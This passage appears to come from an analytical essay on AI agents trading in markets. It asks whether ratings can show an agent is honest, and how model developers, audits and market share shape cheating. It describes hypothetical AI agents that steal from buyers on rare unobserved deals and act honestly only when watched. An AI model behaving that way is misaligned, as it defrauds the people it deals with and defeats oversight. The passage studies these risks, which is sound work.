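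A clean record can't prove that an agent is trustworthy, because an opportunistic agent can also have one. Buyers would need evidence about the agent itself, such as a published goal with technical proof that the agent is running with that goal, or tests that give the agent a chance to steal when it doesn't know it is being watched. Erlei and Meub cite an earlier experiment by Erlei that supports publishing goals. In it, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI model whose goal buyers could see, and public-spirited sellers who did so were able to outcompete selfish ones. However, the buyers in that experiment were people, who cared about the goal, whereas GPT-5.1 buyers mostly looked at the price.

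### Selection among a few developers

Evolutionary arguments about reputation assume a large population in which each member can vary. Most AI agents run on a handful of model families, so much of their behaviour comes from a few companies' training decisions. A principal can change an agent's instructions and tools but can't make the underlying model more honest.

A developer can change much of a market overnight by updating its model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah's team found that the same shop sold a substantially different mix of products, because the preview had favoured the bottom row of the page and the release favoured the top. A change in how readily a model cheats could spread just as fast, and every agent would keep its old ratings.

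Developers can also detect cheating that individual buyers would miss. If a model steals in one of every thousand deals, a single buyer is unlikely to notice, but over a million deals the model would steal about a thousand times. If the developer or an outside auditor can examine enough of those deals, they will see the pattern. Fewer deals then go unobserved, and a disposition to cheat becomes riskier for the developer than for any one seller, because a scandal would affect all of the developer's customers.

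The same developer may also supply the models on both sides of a deal. With Lei's payoffs, cheating adds $2 to a seller's profit and costs the buyer at least $4. A developer that cared equally about all its customers' profits would lose from cheating once half of the victims used its models. A developer with a small share has less reason to object, and its customers who sell might even prefer a model that cheats well on their behalf.

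Competition between so few companies also does little to select for honest models. Principals choose models mainly for ability and price, and could easily miss a difference in how two models behave on rare unobserved deals. If every leading model is honest only when honesty is to its advantage, ratings can't select one that is honest regardless.
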